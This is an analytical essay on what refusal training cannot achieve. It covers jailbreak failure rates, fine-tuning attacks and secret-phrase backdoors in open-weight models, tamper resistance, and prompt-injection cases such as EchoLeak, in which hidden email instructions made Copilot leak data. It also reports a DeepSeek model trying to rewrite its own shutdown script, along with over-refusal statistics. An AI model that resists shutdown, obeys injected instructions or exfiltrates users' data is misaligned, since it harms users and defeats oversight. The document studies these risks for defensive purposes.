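The assumption about the bad source is also strong. Language models give some probability to almost any sequence of tokens, but this doesn't mean that part of the model stays harmful under every prompt and has enough knowledge to do damage. A model that never learned a laboratory procedure might answer a request to explain it and get it wrong. The theorem also leaves out safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier that blocks the prompt or a provider that closes the account. It is a good reason to doubt claims that refusal training has made misuse impossible, but it doesn't estimate how much time or money an attacker would need.

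### What the model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that misuse would continue even if no wording could get past a model's refusal training. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, and an honest colleague could send the same email. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

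The same problem arises in computer security, where an engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find a program's flaws. If their prompts are identical, the model assigns the same probabilities to every possible reply, so training cannot make it help one and refuse the other. The developer can only decide whether to answer the request for everyone who sends it. If, hypothetically, one sender in 1,000 were a criminal, refusing would turn away 999 legitimate users for each criminal.

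A criminal can also divide a harmful project into harmless parts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about general laboratory work, such as how to keep cells alive. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add a misleading frame later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones, so even a model that never wrote anything false would be useful to a propagandist.

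They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user intends, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to generate them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

A stronger reply is that models can weigh context, since real conversations often contain clues. For example, a man who asks a model to write a letter from a bank may already have asked it how to find pensioners' phone numbers. To test whether training could help models notice such clues, Yeo and colleagues trained them to state what the user seemed to want before answering. The training used 100 disguised harmful requests and several times as many harmless ones.

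Training the models to identify the harmful purpose of a disguised request worked much better than the researchers' extra refusal training. Against the same method of disguise, failure rates fell to 19 per cent for Llama, 22 for Qwen and 40 for GPT-4.1 mini. The models also refused fewer harmless requests than models with other defences did. However, each disguised request still contained its harmful purpose, and the researchers used the plain version as the correct answer in training. A request for an ordinary-looking email may contain no such purpose.

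OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the danger comes from the wider context instead of an explicit request. This helps when a conversation contains clues, but otherwise the context has to come from somewhere else. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Astra can treat two identical requests differently, but only because OpenAI's monitoring has supplied information that the requests did not contain.

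### How often current models fail to refuse

Testers can measure refusal training separately by switching off the added layers. OpenAI did this for Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, which it released in July 2026. The scores below are the proportions of acceptable replies to biology prompts. Dual-use prompts ask for information with both legitimate and harmful uses.

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
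|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: reply was not unsafe | 0.900 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.943 |
| Dual-use: reply was not unsafe | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.911 |
| Benign: model did not needlessly refuse | 0.848 | 0.696 | 0.917 | 0.989 |

Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate of unsafe replies to severe prompts rose from 4.2 to 5.7 per cent, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. Needless refusals fell from 8.3 to 1.1 per cent, after reaching 30.4 per cent with GPT-5.4. Sol did better than GPT-5.2 on both the severe and the benign prompts, so a developer can improve safety and helpfulness at once, even though the change from GPT-5.5 looks like a trade-off between them. The small differences may also be due to chance, since a gap of 1.5 percentage points would not be surprising in a test with, for example, 300 severe prompts.

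These rates are much higher than the rate of unsafe replies in ordinary use. OpenAI's biology prompts include artificial examples and prompts from people who were trying to make the model fail. For its general tests of prohibited content, the company chose conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

To estimate what would happen in ordinary use, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the results. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. Prohibited sexual content was more common, at about 70 in every 100,000 replies, up from 50 for GPT-5.5. These estimates depend on the accuracy of the labels and include only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The rates are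 low partly because most people never ask for anything prohibited, so they are weak evidence of how Sol responds to those who do.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. The failure rate therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. A refusal score does not measure how much legitimate work a model also turns away, since a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. OpenAI says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests overall, but it expected the new model's cyber safeguards to obstruct more legitimate work at launch than it would like. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and other developers' models may do better or worse.

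### What happens when someone keeps trying

A person whose request fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At Sol's failure rate of 0.41, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is more than 99 per cent. At Astra's rate of 0.085, which is almost five times lower, the chance is still about 59 per cent (1 − 0.915¹⁰). To keep it below 1 per cent, a developer would need to reduce the failure rate to about 0.001, 85 times lower than Astra's.

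Real attempts are not independent, however. The 8.5 per cent is an average over many requests, and some are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose that half of them never succeed and the other half succeed 17 per cent of the time. The average is still 8.5 per cent, but ten attempts at a randomly chosen request would produce at least one success only about 42 per cent of the time. If every request either always succeeded or always failed, repeating it would not help at all. The formula's 59 per cent is therefore an upper limit for someone who sends the same request ten times.

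Someone who learns from each refusal can do better. In the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, the best single method worked on 84 per cent of the requests to Claude v1.3, but for every request, at least one of the 28 methods worked. But the provider of a hosted model may close an account before its owner has made many attempts. The cyber test consists of jailbreaks, so someone without jailbreaking skill would probably start with a much lower chance than 8.5 per cent.

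Some crimes also require a model's help many times. OpenAI argues that a model gives meaningful help with a cyberattack only over dozens or hundreds of turns. Suppose that a project has 20 steps, each step needs a separate jailbreak, and the attacker has a 59 per cent chance of finding one within ten attempts. The chance of completing every step is 0.59²⁰, or about one in 40,000. A universal jailbreak would remove most of this protection, because the attacker could use it at every step. This is why OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about those that work on a single task.

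### Is training improving fast enough?

OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 results in July 2026 and its Astra results less than two months later. If each new generation reduced failures on the cyber tests as much as Astra did, three more generations would bring the failure rate below 0.1 per cent. Supporters of this view can also cite OpenAI's report that Astra is safer on harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones. This may be because a more capable model is better at understanding what a user is trying to do.

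But one large improvement does not establish a trend, and the previous generation showed no such gain. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol against attackers who adapted over a long conversation, the model did about as well as GPT-5.5, and slightly worse on severe biology requests. The tests can also include only attacks that somebody has already thought of, so a model may do well on them and still fail against others, as Claude v1.3 did.

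The acceptable failure rate also falls as models become more capable. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. One successful attack on such a model could do far more damage than several on its predecessors. OpenAI does not rely on the 91.5 per cent, and initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It had already said, when discussing GPT-5.6, that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and UK AISI found them in every round of testing the complete system.

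Refusal training may already be good enough for less serious harms. A company might reasonably accept 8.6 harassing replies in 100,000. But even a model that scored 100 per cent on every refusal test could write the fraudulent bank letter.

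## What is left of the training when others can retrain the model?

OpenAI's test results apply to models whose weights are unchanged. A model's refusals depend on its weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the refusals by fine-tuning it further.

A person who wants a model without refusals may not need to train one. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose refusals people had removed using one particular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Many are probably versions of the same few originals, and some users have legitimate reasons to want them, such as avoiding refusals of harmless requests.

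### Why refusals cost less to remove than to add

Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to teach a model to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Someone removing refusals doesn't have to distinguish between the two. They also don't have to teach the model how to answer, because it learned that in pretraining. If refusal training has mostly changed the first few words of a reply, as in the Llama 2 and Gemma experiments described earlier, a small amount of retraining can undo it.

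For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) spent less than $0.20 retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, then gave it 330 harmful requests. The share of replies that received the worst possible harmfulness score was 88.8 per cent, up from 1.8 per cent before retraining. With somewhat more retraining, the rate for the open-weight Llama 2 rose from 0.3 to about 80 per cent. These models are now old, but Microsoft (2026) reported that minimal retraining also weakened the safeguards of 15 newer open-weight models. It also noted that safety training still reduces harmful output in many ordinary deployments.

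The Deep Ignorance experiments showed that knowledge is harder to restore if the developer filtered it out of the training data. This is because the person retraining the model has to supply that knowledge.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do a particular job better. Qi and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Its rate of worst-scoring replies rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent, and Llama 2's rose from 0.3 to 16.1. (GPT-3.5 Turbo started from a higher rate here than in the other experiment because the researchers used a different system prompt.)

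They suggest two possible reasons. The model may partly forget its refusal training while learning something else, or training it to be more helpful may upset the balance between helpfulness and refusal. Either could affect a company that turns a general assistant into a tutor for teenagers. If the company tests only whether the tutor explains algebra well, it may not notice that the tutor has also become more willing to explain how to make a weapon.

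In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning newer open-weight models on harmless data still made them more likely to give harmful answers, with little loss of ability.

### What the host of a fine-tuning service can do

A company that fine-tunes its hosted model for customers has more control than one that has published the weights. It can screen the customer's data, add examples of refusals, test the finished model and decline to serve it. Qi and colleagues tried several of these measures in 2023, with mixed results.

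OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests in the researchers' training data. GPT-4, which the researchers used as a judge, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score, so better screening was possible. But neither flagged another small dataset that contained nothing openly harmful, even though training on it removed most of the model's refusals. Screening also reduces privacy, because the provider has to inspect data that may include sensitive records such as a hospital's patient notes.

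Mixing 100 examples of safe behaviour into the harmful dataset reduced the rate of worst-scoring replies from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still far above the original model's 1.8. Tests of a retrained model can also miss a hidden change. The researchers made one model that gave worst-scoring replies to 4.2 per cent of harmful requests in an ordinary test, but to 63.3 per cent when the requests included a secret phrase.

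Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about these weaknesses before publishing, so their results do not measure current services. If screening and testing both fail, the provider can still run classifiers on the customer's conversations and close the account.

### Training a model to resist retraining

A developer who publishes the weights cannot supervise later fine-tuning, so some researchers have tried to make the model itself harder to alter. The best-known method, TAR, came from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The training software makes a temporary copy of the model, retrains the copy as an attacker might, and measures how harmful it has become. It then adjusts the original model so that copies retrained in this way will be less harmful. In simplified form, it looks for weights w that minimise

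a × average harm(w after simulated retraining) + b × loss of ordinary ability(w)

The average covers the attacks the developer chose to simulate. The developer sets the constants a and b according to how much ability they are willing to give up for resistance. Unlike ordinary refusal training, which optimizes only the model's current behavior, this method also optimizes how the model would behave after someone retrained it.

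TAR's developers claimed that it was the first method to withstand the attacks in their evaluation, which covered both dangerous knowledge and refusals, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was possible. But the first claim depends on which attacks they chose, and an attacker can try other data and settings. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found a large gap between developers' claims and outside tests. Developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best result in tests by other researchers was only several hundred.

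To make such claims comparable, Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, trying many settings for each. Five of the models had extra protection against tampering or other attacks. An automatic evaluator scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 meant a fully compliant, specific and convincing answer. The researchers compared only tampering that lowered a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, one model became more willing to answer harmful requests, but its general score fell from 59 to 18 per cent, so its answers would probably have been less useful to a criminal.

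Every model could still score above 0.74 for harmfulness after tampering. The TAR model's highest harmfulness score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same model without TAR. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on the general test, compared with about 45 per cent for the unprotected model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of that difference. When the researchers applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced average harmfulness after malicious retraining from 0.85 to 0.79 in one and had no effect on the other two.

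Some defences did better against a weaker attack that used much less harmful data and at most 64 training steps. After the researchers tuned a method called Booster, it reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore be more useful on a hosted service, where the provider can limit how much retraining a customer does, than in a model that anyone can download. Most of the tests used models with no more than 8 billion weights, but two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter.

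### Which protections survive a download

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the monitoring, account bans and compulsory classifiers available when hosting it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss as permanent, and adds that the developer can't improve the safeguards as people find weaknesses in them.

A provider's filters can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model had the chance to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. The model tried to do so in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them. Someone who runs a downloaded copy does not have these filters unless they install their own.

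Many users of open-weight models want protection from leaks and badly behaved agents, and they can still install it themselves. A hospital, for example, can limit which records its assistant may read, require approval before it sends anything and keep it in a sandbox. But once the weights are released, the developer can't impose these protections on someone who wants to misuse the model. The developer also can't stop downloaded copies from revealing private information that the model memorised.

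A developer can still decide whether and when to release the weights. Under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, approval to offer a model through the company's servers does not count as approval to publish its weights. Offering a model only through its own servers at first gives a developer time to discover misuse while it can still close accounts. The developer can also retrain the model to see what an attacker could achieve, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025.

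Hosting companies could test uploaded models, restrict downloads or remove models that people have altered to comply with harmful requests. This would make such models harder to find, but people could still share copies elsewhere. The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face show that the site does not remove them all.

Other safeguards do not depend on the model. A company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks may stop someone whether their instructions came from an altered model, a hosted model or a textbook. They fail if the buyer finds a company that does not screen orders, or can make the DNA without ordering it. A bank can also protect a pensioner from fraud by delaying an unusual transfer, whichever model wrote the letter that deceived them.

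### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models can also protect private data because, as AISI points out, an organisation can run one on its own machines without sending information to the developer. The organisation can adapt the model to its work, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to weights.

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives an example from the same month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Safeguards on advanced closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack because they misclassified the work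 as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead.

Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because a security company may benefit immediately from a model that a hospital's small IT department has no time to use.

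Supporters of open release also appeal to marginal risk, the extra harm that releasing a model would cause beyond what people can already do without it. If an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding another may achieve little and deprive honest users of a better tool. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compares the deliberately retrained gpt-oss with existing open and closed models to assess this marginal risk. Even after retraining, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high biological risk.

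How much risk a release appears to add depends on which models it is compared with. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will compare future models with both the strongest downloadable model and leading closed models. But a closed model with classifiers and account monitoring is less useful to a criminal than an equally capable downloadable one, so comparing them on ability alone would understate the added risk. A series of releases can also add a lot of risk even if each is only slightly more capable than the last, because each one raises the baseline for the next.

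### How long a restriction on hosted models lasts

Releasing a model adds less risk once others have published something similar. To estimate how soon that happens, researchers look for the earlier closed model that a new open one matches, then count the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used an index of general ability to estimate an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on the index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

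The lag in computer security seems somewhat longer. In mid-2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on short security tasks and a closed model from nearly seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, but it used a different measure, so this is not evidence that the gap has widened again.

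If that lag continued, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, around March or April 2027. It could take longer, as AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in ability that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

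During those months, organisations with access to restricted models can find and fix flaws before criminals have comparable tools without safeguards. Once an open model catches up, it may be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched on that test.

Open models can already do damage, even though they lag behind closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Restricting access to Astra does not prevent attacks made with open models like GLM-5.3.

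## Can training stop an assistant from leaking data it can read?

Restricting access to a powerful model does not help the employee in the earlier example, whose assistant followed instructions in a stranger's email and forwarded a confidential contract. She is a legitimate user, and the assistant has to read her messages to summarise them. Developers now train models to ignore instructions from strangers, and the best models do this much more reliably than models from 2025 did. However, an attacker can send many emails, and data can leak if the assistant follows the instructions in just one of them.

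### An innocent user and a stranger's text

Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection reaches the model during an innocent user's request. The attacker may not have an account for the provider to close. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a web page whose hidden text leads an AI agent to share its user's emails or drain their bank account. NIST calls this agent hijacking.

A user may never find out that their agent has been manipulated. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user asks it to check for urgent email. Text in a fake marketing message leads the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. Most agents keep a log of their actions, but these logs are usually too long and complicated for people to check.

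Web developers dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection, years ago. SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. If a website inserts whatever a visitor types straight into a command, a visitor who types SQL instead of a name may be able to read or change the whole database. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with gaps for the visitor's text. The database treats whatever fills the gaps as data and never runs it as a command.

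In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warned security engineers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* not to expect a remedy for language models like the one for SQL injection. His example is a recruitment system that gives a model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV. A candidate could hide a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it. The instruction and the CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so nothing forces the model to treat the CV only as data.

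Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends, train the model to give priority to the real instruction, or use a detector to look for injected ones. David C accepts that these techniques make attacks harder, but argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make. He is especially wary of blocking known phrases, because attackers can always reword them. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He made this forecast about current language models before much of the improvement in OpenAI's test scores, but his main advice, to limit the damage a successful injection can do, does not depend on the forecast.

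### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks messages by their source. System messages from the model's provider rank highest, followed by developer messages from whoever built the application, and then user messages. Tool messages rank lowest. They contain whatever a search engine, mailbox or other program returns, so a stranger may have written the text.

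Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from the system message. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose a developer's message forbids sending contracts outside the company, which rules out any response that would send one. The user then asks for a summary, which narrows the allowed responses further. An email contains an instruction to forward a contract to an outside address. None of the allowed responses does that, and the instruction doesn't change which responses are allowed, so the model should ignore it.

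Taken literally, this definition allows a response that both summarises the email and forwards the contract if the developer never mentioned forwarding, because the response satisfies every instruction. OpenAI's newer tests rule this out by counting it as a failure if injected text leads a model to perform tasks outside the user's request. The model then has to judge what the request covered, which is easy for "summarise my email" and much harder for "deal with my email".

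Training a model to follow the hierarchy is difficult because the model can learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password appears. Guo and colleagues therefore used simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering in a fixed format. A second model, with no safety training, wrote a lower-ranked message intended to make the first model break the rule, tested it on that model, and revised it based on the result. The training software then rewarded the first model for following the rule. As the first model improved, the second had to find stronger attacks.

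The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusals of them as failures. When they left these requests out, the model's score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

Training GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, with this method raised its score on a fixed internal test of prompt injection from 0.44 to 1.00. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, its score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The model's science and mathematics scores barely changed, but it became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where it beat the older model o1 in 66 per cent of comparisons, down from 71 per cent before the training.

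Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the model, offered bonuses for success, and let them revise their attacks after each failure. The testers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the retrained one. Each attempt on the retrained model had about a 0.4 per cent chance of success, but the testers made an average of 52 attempts per task. When a second copy of the model checked each response, they succeeded on 7.1 per cent of tasks. The tasks were simple, such as protecting a PIN, so these rates do not apply directly to an email assistant. But persistent people could still get the retrained model to break its rules, even though it had scored 1.00 on the fixed injection test.

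### What the injection scores measure

OpenAI's scores on two of its own tests rose quickly over several generations of models. A perfect score on each is 1. The connectors test covers links between a model and outside services. The other test uses stronger versions of the same attacks, adapted for web search and for function-calling, in which a model operates other software.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
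|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Search and function-calling | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | not given | 0.910 |

Both tests use attacks that OpenAI already knew about, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. In December 2025, OpenAI retrained the agent in its Atlas browser after its own testers found a new class of prompt injection. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), the company warned that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon.

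OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops both tests because recent models do too well on them. It instead reports attacks by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find new attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 per cent of GPT-Red's indirect injection attempts and Astra resisted 99.79 per cent, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but OpenAI also trained Astra against this kind of automated attacker, so Astra may do less well against attackers who work differently.

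Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Dziemian and colleagues report on one with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent performed a harmless task for a user, and the participant controlled part of one email, file, web page or other outside source. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without revealing it in its final response. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the response.

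Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, and the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, so developers cannot rely on general progress to solve the problem.

The participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they needed it to take, which a real attacker usually could not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected message, but they did not test attackers who could respond to the agent and try again within the same conversation.

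Gray Swan later tested Astra on 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, Astra's figure would mean about 0.6 per cent per attempt, roughly three times its failure rate against GPT-Red. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so training may not fully explain the result.

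In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models from different developers. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, and attackers compromised it 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the measure as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. The test probably resembles the one Gray Swan used on Astra, though the attacks may differ.

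The tracker is useful because developers' own results are hard to compare. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent work and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none. Google seems to have improved quickly, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most vulnerable model in the earlier competition. But a low average can hide a serious weakness. If attackers always succeeded in one of a test's 40 scenarios and never in the others, the average success rate would be only 2.5 per cent.

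Gray Swan shares attack data with developers to help them improve their models. This helps users, but a developer may then have trained its model on attacks much like those in the test. *LivePI*, a benchmark from 2026, tried to reproduce real conditions of use for agents. Its attacks succeeded between 10.7 and 29.6 per cent of the time across five recent models, and injection through group chats worked particularly well.

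Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones on Gray Swan's tracker. If a hospital runs an open-weight model itself to keep patients' records from a developer, a stranger's email may therefore divert the assistant from its task more easily than it would a hosted one.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak private data. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that Copilot could read an employee's email and any files the employee had permission to open. An outsider could send one email containing hidden instructions and wait for the employee to ask Copilot about something confidential. If Copilot retrieved the outsider's email along with the company's documents, it could include confidential information in a web address, which the chat window then opened without the employee clicking anything.

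The attack got past three protections. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email because it resembled ordinary business correspondence. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's responses, but it missed one way of writing them. A browser rule called a content security policy allowed the chat window to load material only from approved addresses. One of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that could contact other websites, so the information could leave through that service.

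The link filter and browser rule were ordinary software, and their faults were easier to correct than the classifier's. Engineers can make a filter recognise another link format or remove an address from an approved list, but an attacker can keep rewording an email to get past the classifier.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything, and published an advisory (CVE-2025-32711) in June. Reddy and Gujral report that later changes to Copilot included removing certain links and images from incoming messages. Microsoft also reportedly let organisations stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations, which makes Copilot safer but less useful to anyone who works with customers.

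*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave the EchoLeak flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so EchoLeak is evidence that a widely used product could leak private data, but not that anyone stole data through it.

Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. If a user had connected the feature to Gmail, hidden instructions in an email could make the agent find private information in the inbox and send it to an attacker's website. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers might not have seen the transfer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after receiving the report.

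### Taking away what a leak needs

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both required private data, text from an untrusted source and a way to send the data out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of leak, even if the model would have followed the attacker's instructions. An agent that browses the web but has no access to a mailbox cannot leak emails. An assistant that reads only documents its owner wrote will not encounter a stranger's instructions. An assistant that reads everything but can only display plain text to its user cannot send data to a stranger.

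This is hard to do in practice. Few people would have thought of an image or web address in a chat window as a way to send data out of a company. Untrusted text can arrive through trusted people, as when a colleague saves a job applicant's CV in a shared folder. Many useful tasks, such as answering customers' questions about their orders, need private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. An attacker can also do harm without taking any data, as with the missed contract deadline.

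Security engineers reduce these risks by following the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access its current task requires. Copying a user's permissions is not enough, because Copilot could read only files the employee was allowed to read, yet the attacker could use that access through Copilot. Engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its authority on behalf of an attacker who has less.

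David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company cannot search its files, so an assistant reading the stranger's email should not be able to either. It could still summarise the email, and a separate assistant that had not read it could search the files.

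Another protection is to require the user's approval before risky actions. OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask. It tested this policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent, and its rate of data exfiltration, or sending data where it should not go, fell from 14.1 to 8.8 per cent. The policy did not reduce Astra's exfiltration rate, which was 4.3 per cent without it and 4.5 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

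In these tests, the model had to recognise when to ask the user. A stricter safeguard is for the mail program to hold every message to a new address until the user approves it, whatever the model has decided. The approval window should take the recipient and the attachment's name directly from the mail program, because an attacker who has manipulated the model may also control how it describes the message. Even then, a person who has to approve 50 messages a day will probably stop reading them.

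### An email assistant with and without a rule

Consider a company with 1,000 employees, each with an assistant that can read their email, search shared files and send messages. An attacker sends every employee a differently worded email with instructions to forward a confidential contract. The company relies on training alone, and each email has a 0.5 per cent chance of success. This is an invented figure, but it is close to the rate per attempt that Gray Swan's results imply for Astra. On average, five assistants will forward the contract. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

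1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

If better training made each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the chance of at least one leak would still be about 39 per cent. To reduce it below 1 per cent, the company would need a model that failed about once in 100,000 attempts. The attempts would not be fully independent, since the assistants all use the same model and some of the emails would be similar. This could make a leak less likely, but it could also mean that one successful wording works on hundreds of assistants.

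The company then sets its mail program to let an assistant send messages only to colleagues and to outside contacts that the employee has personally approved. The attacker's emails still divert about five assistants, and each tries to forward the contract. The mail program blocks these messages because the recipient's address is not approved. It would do the same if the attacker had diverted all 1,000 assistants.

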